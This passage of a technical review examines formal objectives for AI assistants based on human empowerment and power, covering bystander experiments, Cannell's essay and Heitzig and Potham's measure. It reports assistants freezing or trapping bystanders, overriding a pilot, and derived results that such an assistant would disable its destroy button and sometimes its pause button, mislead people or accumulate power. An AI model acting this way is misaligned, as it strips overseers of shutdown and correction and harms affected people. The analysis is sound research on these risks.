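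Here $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant's. A positive $D_B$ means that the bystander has less control than they would with the reference assistant. Unlike the penalties for lost options in an earlier section, $D_B$ measures what the bystander's actions can achieve, and the assistant isn't penalised for it.

Their Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a tradeoff if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both compared with the reference assistant. Let $m$ be how much more often the trained assistant chooses tradeoffs, with later choices counting for less, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If

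$$m\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

then $D_B$ is positive. For example, five extra tradeoffs that each cost the bystander 0.2 bits add up to a loss of 1 bit, which outweighs any gain below 1 bit.

This is correct but nearly trivial, since it amounts to saying that the bystander ends up worse off if their losses exceed their gains. The proof does not use the size of the user's gain. The harder question is how often an assistant that helps its user will choose such tradeoffs, which Yang and colleagues investigate with experiments.

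They generated 100 layouts of a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves elsewhere when they reach it, and boxes can block their way. One version of the assistant maximises the user's empowerment. Another infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. The reference assistant acts at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

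| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around and push or pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a significant difference only for the two assistants that could move any box. With goal inference, the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less incentive to freeze the bystander because it already estimated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

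In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the other assistants caused harm in less obvious ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in the corner where they started, because the user never needed to go there.

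Whether the last case counts as disempowerment depends on the reference assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering them by comparison. It causes no loss compared with an assistant that does nothing. Both comparisons may be useful, but failing to free the bystander is different from trapping them.

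A layout counts toward these rates however small the bystander's loss is, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%. Most of the rates for the walking assistants are close to that. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that bystanders usually did at least as well with those assistants as with a random one. Only the 96% rate is clear evidence of systematic harm. The layouts also aren't typical of shared spaces, because the program that generates them always starts with boxes around the user and usually keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path.

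The definition uses the assistant's real policy, but the algorithm scores each position by letting everyone move at random for three steps. A bystander whom the assistant is about to freeze can therefore score as high as one it will leave alone.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Suppose a sliding door has two positions. In the first, the user can reach three outcomes and the bystander only one. In the second, each can reach two. An assistant that maximises only the user's empowerment chooses the first position, which gives the user 1.58 bits and the bystander none. An assistant that maximises the sum chooses the second, which gives each of them 1 bit, for a total of 2.

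Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 new layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward went up, but the user's reward fell significantly. People may not want to buy an assistant that makes them worse off to benefit their neighbours, even if everyone would be better off with all assistants working this way. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

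### Is empowerment almost all we need?

The experiments involve small tasks, but some people see empowerment as a possible goal for very powerful AI. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that such an AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values. His reasoning is that knowledge, wealth, health and influence help people achieve almost any long-term goal, so an AI that provides them would help even with goals people haven't thought of yet. On this view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could be nearly identical, except in whether they maximise their own empowerment or ours.

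In the comments, Cannell puts the central claim as a limit. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the state of the world at time $t$, let $P(w_t)$ be how much power they have in it, and let $f$ be the procedure that finds the best plan. Then, for a wide range of values,

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

If a person is patient enough, the plan that gives them the most power should be about the same as the plan that gives them the most of what they want.

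Room B is a counterexample. Someone who wants $x_1$ should leave B for it, however patient they are, but an assistant that maximises their empowerment will try to keep them in B if waiting is possible. The person's best plan and the assistant's plan are the same only until the person enters B, and Turner and colleagues' theorems support Cannell's argument only up to that point. Cannell's limit is more plausible in a world where people can keep getting what they want without giving anything up.

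Several commenters made a similar objection. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI of this kind would try to get people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell largely accepts this for short-term wants, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, and proposes that the AI learn those wants directly and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title includes "almost". Cannell adds that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, people who spend money on friends gain social influence. That may be true, but few people would give influence as their reason for seeing friends.

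People also deliberately make commitments that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can no longer travel as freely. Commenters on Cannell's essay mention tourists who board a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. JenniferRM raises the case of a person who decides to die after a very long and full life. Cannell replies that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, since most people who consider it would rather end their suffering and live. Another commenter notes that several countries allow euthanasia and argues that it can be the right choice.

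A milder version of this conflict occurred with Du and colleagues' spacecraft. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a landed craft can reach fewer places. Cannell attributes this to the short horizon, arguing that if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would give the pilot more power than hovering until the fuel ran out. This seems right, but it means the designer has to choose a horizon that fits the person's plans. Cannell's essay describes a similar result by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose assistant tried to give another agent more choices. The assistant stepped aside to let the other agent walk down a tunnel to a reward when it planned far enough ahead, but blocked the tunnel when its horizon was shorter, because an agent inside a tunnel has few choices.

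More power can also give a person more ways to go wrong. One commenter imagines an AI that forces a person to sit at a box which encrypts each of their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous empowerment because different actions lead to different universes, but they can't work out which action leads to anything they want. The same problem arises in room B if someone removes the labels from the exits. The person's empowerment is still 1.58 bits, but they have to choose blindly and do no better on average than in room A. The commenter adds that people may sensibly want less power, for example so that they can't destroy the sun with a typo.

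Cannell partly anticipates the encryption box. Cannell says that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that a useful measure should ignore options people can't realistically work out. Channel capacity counts those options. Heitzig and Potham similarly say that earlier work on empowerment leaves out people's limited rationality and whether they can reach their goals.

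They also object that this work doesn't specify how to combine the power of several people. Cannell leaves that question open but suggests that treating humanity as a single coordinated agent might be enough. The sliding door example illustrates a problem with this. If each person can reach two outcomes, the pair can bring about four combinations, which gives the single agent 2 bits of empowerment. Suppose a third position of the door lets the user reach five outcomes and the bystander only one. The pair can then bring about five combinations, or 2.32 bits, so the AI would choose this position and leave the bystander with no choice.

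## Human power measured by the goals a person could attain

An assistant that treated two people as a single agent would choose the third position of the sliding door, which gives the user five outcomes and the bystander one. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that avoids this by measuring each person's power separately and giving extra weight to people with little power. Unlike the empowerment literature, they measure power by how many goals a person could attain and how reliably.

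They build the objective in layers, starting with one person's chance of attaining one goal, then combining these chances into that person's power, and then adding up power over people and time. At each layer they list conditions that a good measure should meet and prove which formulas meet them.

### From one goal to one person's power

A goal $g$ is again a set of acceptable states, and the person's capability to attain it from state $s$ is

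$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The assistant averages over next states $s'$, assuming that this person pursues $g$, other people pursue randomly drawn goals, and the assistant follows its own policy. Capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person would attain $g$ if they pursued it. The assistant does not have to guess which goal the person has, because it does the same calculation for every goal on a list.

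Individual power combines the capabilities:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Each part of this formula follows from one or two of the conditions:

- The names of the goals don't matter, and a goal that is equally attainable in two positions doesn't affect which position is better. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, and multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes which position is better. Each term must then be a power of the capability, $C^\zeta$.
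- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The exponent $\zeta$ must then be greater than 1.
- If someone plays two unconnected games and each goal combines a goal from one game with a goal from the other, their powers in the two games add up. This requires the logarithm.

Suppose a person could attain each of two goals with probability 0.5, and a change in the world makes the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With $\zeta = 1$, the sum of the probabilities raised to the power $\zeta$ stays at 1. With $\zeta = 2$ it rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and with $\zeta = 1/2$ it falls.

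Take the three outcomes as the goals in the rooms example, with no discounting, $\zeta = 2$ and no goal already attained:

| Room | Capabilities for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Sum of squares | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | −1.58 |

Rooms A and B have the same scores as under empowerment, but C now scores below A. The capabilities add up to 1 in both A and C. Squaring leaves the certain outcome in A at 1 but shrinks each of the three chances in C to 1/9, so they add up to only 1/3. With an exponent of 1, A and C would both score 0.

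Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$ partly because of this table. In B the person determines the outcome, in C chance determines it, and in A neither does. They argue that B and C should therefore be equally far from zero, which happens only when $\zeta = 2$.

It isn't clear, though, that a person is worse off in C than in A. Someone who is equally likely to want each outcome gets the one they want a third of the time in either room, and the worst-case measure of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ranks C above A. The best argument for preferring A is that people can plan around an outcome they know is coming. But if the model covers enough of the future, those plans are already included as additional goals the person could attain, so the exponent rewards reliability a second time.

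Heitzig and Potham's own version requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so that power is never negative. If being in the room counts as a goal, each sum rises by 1 and the scores become 1, 2 and 0.42 bits, in the same order.

### Adding up power over people and time

The combined power of everyone at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ is positive. Some of the conditions repeat the earlier ones, with people in place of goals. Another says that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing, so the measure is mostly about people who lack power. The exponential form then follows from either of two conditions about inequality. One says that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, provided the stronger person stays at least as strong. The other says that some losses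 to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

If every outcome is certain once chosen and $\xi = 1$, then $2^{-W_h}$ is 1 divided by the number of outcomes open to the person. For the sliding door:

| Outcomes for the user | Outcomes for the bystander | Sum of individual powers | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.58 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.32 | −0.26 |

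The assistant now chooses the position in which each person has two outcomes. It would do so even if the alternative gave the user a million outcomes, because the bystander's single outcome alone adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version. Suppose everyone has one bit of power, which is a choice between two certain outcomes. If $k \leq 2^\xi - 1$, no gain to $k$ others can make up for taking away one person's only choice. With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person from losing that choice for the benefit of one other person, but not of two. If three people have two options each, the assistant will take away one person's choice to give the others five options each, because $1 + 1/5 + 1/5$ is less than $3/2$. Protecting each person against gains to 999 others requires a $\xi$ of about 10. Gains to people who already have a lot of power are less able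 to outweigh someone else's loss, because those people have little weight in the sum. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to 512 people who have 10 bits each could make up for the loss of one person's last choice.

The trade-offs are milder between people with many options. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of this work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that taking one option from someone who has a large number $k$ requires giving at least two more to another person who has $k$, or at least five more to someone who has $2k$.

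Long-term power adds up $P$ over the future:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \geq t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\,\Big]$$

The conditions no longer determine the formula here, since they allow three forms for both time and uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose the form that makes the assistant avoid uneven power over time ($\eta > 0$) and uncertainty about future power ($\rho > 0$). With $\rho = 1$, maximising $L$ is the same as maximising the expected discounted sum of a reward of $-2^{-\eta P(s)}$ per step. This is a modal reward, since $P$ depends on what people could do. The reward also depends on the assistant's policy, because a person's chance of attaining a goal depends on what the assistant will do.

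The reward is always negative, so a future that ends sooner accumulates fewer losses. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power now, with $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.9$. If the model ends at this step, the sum is 0.5 and $L = 1$. If there is one more step, in which the person has 2 bits, the sum is 0.725 and $L$ falls to 0.46, although the person has gained power. The formula alone doesn't prevent this, but a designer can avoid it by making every final state last forever, as Heitzig and Potham do in one of their examples.

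The assistant maximises $L$ only softly. It chooses actions at random, but an action that scores one bit higher is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and an assistant that maximised it fully might sacrifice those aspects.

### How long the assistant keeps someone waiting

An assistant that maximises someone's channel capacity will try to keep them in room B. Maximising their individual power instead removes this incentive, because a person the assistant never lets out can't attain any of the three goals.

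Suppose the person asks for an exit at every step, and the assistant commits to opening it with probability $p$ each time. Both discount factors are 0.9, $\zeta$ is 2 and the other parameters are 1. The person's capability for each goal is then $C = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$, and the assistant receives a reward of $-1/(3C^2)$ for each step in B. After the person leaves, they have attained one goal and can attain no others, so the reward is −1 per step, for a discounted total of −10.

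| Probability of opening the exit | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −9.41 |
| 1/2 | −9.09 |
| 1/3 | −8.98 |
| 1/10 | −12.56 |
| 0 | $-\infty$ |

The best probability is about 1/3, so the person has to ask three times on average. This is much better than waiting forever, but the assistant still delays someone who knows what they want. The delay comes from rewarding the assistant for power the person has not yet used, and a lower $\gamma_h$ would penalize such delays more.

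### Behaviour derived from the formulas

Heitzig and Potham use small models with known parameters to derive what the assistant would do in several stylised situations. Nobody has observed this behaviour in a working system.

One situation concerns the number of options to offer. Suppose a person can choose among $k$ actions, each of which attains a different goal, but sometimes picks the wrong one. They choose the right action $e^{\beta_h}$ times as often as any particular wrong one. More options then mean more mistakes, and power is highest at about

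$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 6. The person has 0.89 bits of power with three options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options. The same calculation applies to the version of room B with the exit labels removed. A person who chooses blindly attains each goal a third of the time, so their power is −1.58 bits, the same as in C.

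The assistant also asks people to confirm their orders. Suppose someone wants one of two tasks done, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the assistant acts on the first order, the person's capability is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, because the person usually doesn't confirm a mistaken order and can start again. Asking for two lowers it to 0.958, because the person fails to confirm correct orders more often and everything takes longer. An assistant that considers only present power therefore asks once, and one that also values future power may ask more often.

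Commitments raise people's power by letting them know what to expect. In an example from the 2025 version, an assistant can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the assistant simply does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it secretly plans to respond to the buttons, the person has to press one at random, which gives them −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational person has 1 bit.

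The last formal result concerns buttons that pause or destroy the assistant. Being able to press a button adds to a person's power, but pressing it takes away the assistant's help. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will usually disable the destroy button, because that loss is permanent, and leave the pause button working unless people use it too often or depend on the assistant too much. In their example, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and the assistant leaves the pause button working if the person presses it in fewer than about one step in 11.

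Their proof seems to contain a mistake, however. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, a state in which the person has $y$ bits of power should contribute a reward of $-2^{-y}$, but the proof uses $-1/y$. With the correct reward, having only the pause button is better than having neither button if

$$\gamma_r\, p\, (2^d - 1) < 1$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person pauses the assistant at a given step and $d$ is the number of bits they lose while it is paused. For $d = 2$, the limit on $p$ is about 1/3. For the 10 bits in their example it is about one in 1,000. The general pattern survives, but a very helpful assistant would disable its pause button far more readily than the proposition suggests.

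Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour they expect but don't prove. The assistant would tend to follow social norms, because people rely on them when making plans, and would usually divide resources equally. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. And it might gain more power for itself than for anyone else, for example by doing research that only it could understand.

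In the 2025 version's one experiment, Heitzig and Potham trained an assistant in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The assistant didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the method can work in a small world. However, opening the door also increases the number of cells the person can reach, so an assistant that maximised channel capacity would probably have learned the same behaviour.

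### Which goals, and how people pursue them

Individual power requires two things that channel capacity doesn't, a list of goals and a model of how people act on each of them.

The list of goals affects the scores even when the world stays the same. Suppose the goals in the rooms example are all the non-empty sets of outcomes, including sets such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$". Room A then scores 2 bits, because $x_1$ satisfies four of the seven goals, although the person there has no choice. Room B scores 2.81 and C scores 1.42. The order is unchanged, but the difference between A and B falls from 1.58 bits to 0.81. Counting all goals equally therefore does not make the measure neutral, because whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide the goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this could distort the measure and suggest making each state a goal, which moves the decision to whoever defines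 the states.

The assistant's model of people has to predict what someone would do to pursue each goal, including goals they don't have. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model that mixes habits with imperfect planning. The model may also predict that people plan better in some states than in others, which would give the assistant a reason to lead people to those states. If the model is wrong, the assistant may believe it is empowering people when it isn't. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent researchers to look for ways it could happen.

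People also change as they use an assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies a system that can only give advice. At each step the person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can increase $\varepsilon$, so a person who is always free to ignore the advice may gradually stop ignoring it. In one example, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by never building up reliance when sessions last fifteen rounds, but starts to build it up when they last sixteen.

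Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, and considers Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure, individual power, the closest existing one. The two differ in room B if the adviser always tells people to do whatever they were going to do. Each goal has a capability of 1 however large $\varepsilon$ is, so individual power stays at 1.58 bits. But someone who wants $x_1$ can guarantee it only with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, because the adviser could recommend the wrong exit instead. Individual power depends on what the adviser is expected to do, so someone who doesn't trust the adviser's model of itself will prefer Oberman's measure, which depends on the worst the adviser could do.

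As a partial remedy for dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer have the assistant assume it might break down or become corrupted at any step, which gives it a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a person has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and an observer sees the sequence of states that follows but not the goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\tau)$ between the goal $G$ and this trajectory $\tau$. It measures how much the observer can learn about the goal from the trajectory.

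Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

$$F(s) \;\leq\; I(G;\tau) \;\leq\; I(A \to \tau) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

The last term is closed-loop empowerment, and the term before it is the directed information that the person's actions carry when they pursue their goals. This directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum directed information over a set of behaviours that includes the person's own. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

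The floor $F$ comes from individual power. Assume that no trajectory can satisfy two goals, and let the observer guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. The guess is right at least as often as the average capability, which is at least $2^W/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain anyone who guesses that well can be. When $W$ is at least 0, this gives

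$$F = \frac{2^W}{N}\,W + \Big(1 - \frac{2^W}{N}\Big)\log_2 \frac{N - 2^W}{N-1}$$

and when $W$ is lower, the floor is 0. For the rooms, again with $\zeta = 2$:

| Room | Individual power | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B, with exits that work 90% of the time | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| C | −1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

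Effective empowerment falls to zero in room B when the person there always takes $x_1$, but goal revelation doesn't, because it averages over the goals the person might have had. The person can act deterministically, and the only uncertainty is which goal they were given.

Revelation can be low because different goals lead to the same behaviour or because different behaviours have the same results. For instance, if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

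### Control over things that no goal concerns

The theorem guarantees that high individual power comes with high revelation and high empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the reverse can fail completely. In their example, a person is in a hall with four adjoining rooms and a board of seven switches, and wants to enter one of the rooms. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has three steps.

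If the switches work, then at each step the person can flip any one of them or wait. Eight choices per step give $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable trajectories, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That gives 13 trajectories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
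|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore lock every door. The difference grows without limit as the number of switches or the amount of time increases. Ji and colleagues avoided the same problem in their trained agents by choosing which variables counted towards empowerment.

Individual power gives the right answer here because the list of goals includes the rooms and leaves out the switches. If every state were a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for cases where nobody wants to write a list, the result would reverse. Within three steps, the person can attain 64 arrangements of the switches, counting the present one, but can be in only five places. Without discounting, individual power would be 6 bits with working switches and 2.32 bits with working doors. Counting goals therefore excludes irrelevant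 control only if someone has already decided what is relevant.

### The wrong labels

High revelation doesn't guarantee that people get what they want either. Suppose someone moves the signs in room B so that the sign for $x_1$ leads to $x_2$, the sign for $x_2$ leads to $x_3$, and the sign for $x_3$ leads to $x_1$. An observer who knows about the change can still work out every goal from the outcome, so revelation stays at 1.58 bits, and so does empowerment. But nobody attains their goal, so individual power falls to minus infinity.

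Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that exchanging the results of pursuing different goals never changes revelation when the goals are equally likely. In their example, an interface delivers the right one of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Exchanging the two results leaves revelation at 0.9 bits but lowers the person's chance of success from 90% to 0.

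A person who noticed the change would soon learn to follow a different sign, so whether individual power reflects the problem depends on the model of the person. If the assistant assumes that people know where every exit leads, it will calculate a capability of 1 for each goal whatever the signs show. The assistant's model must include people's belief in the signs, which channel capacity leaves out.

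### Measuring revelation in practice

Nobody can observe what a person would have achieved with goals they didn't have, so individual power can't be read off a record of what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on revelation, which also allows goals to overlap. It compares $\bar{P}$, the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued, with $\bar{K}/N$, where $\bar{K}$ is the average number of the $N$ goals that an interaction satisfies:

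$$I(G;\tau) \;\geq\; \bar{P}\log_2\frac{\bar{P}}{\bar{K}/N} + (1-\bar{P})\log_2\frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-\bar{K}/N}$$

If there are ten goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and an average interaction satisfies two of the ten, the bound is 1.2 bits. If people attain their goals only as often as they would by chance, the bound is 0.

A company could use this to check whether its users are losing control over what an AI system does for them, if it can find out what they were trying to do. It would need to look at $\bar{P}$ as well as the bound, because the bound would still be 0.32 bits if people never attained their own goal but each interaction satisfied two others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a system to increase the bound, since this would make the bound a less reliable measurement.

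### How often the measures agree

The switches and the wrong labels are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal. They set the exponent to 1, which the theorem allows but Heitzig and Potham's conditions don't.

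On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. In 57.8% of environments, the same state out of the 50 was best by both empowerment and revelation. The same state was best by both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. This figure also holds for revelation and individual power, because the floor here always increases with individual power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two measures that picked states at random would agree only 2% of the time. Near misses were also common, with the highest-floor state averaging the 96th percentile for revelation. In environments like these, an assistant that maximised one measure would usually score well on the others. But the environments leave out the causes of the earlier failures, since every outcome matters to someone and all the labels are correct. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and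 outcomes grew, and real assistants have far more of both.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that an AI system could safely maximise individual power, revelation or empowerment by itself. They single out the list of goals as a weakness of individual power, because an assistant that maximises this measure may be able to influence which goals are listed.
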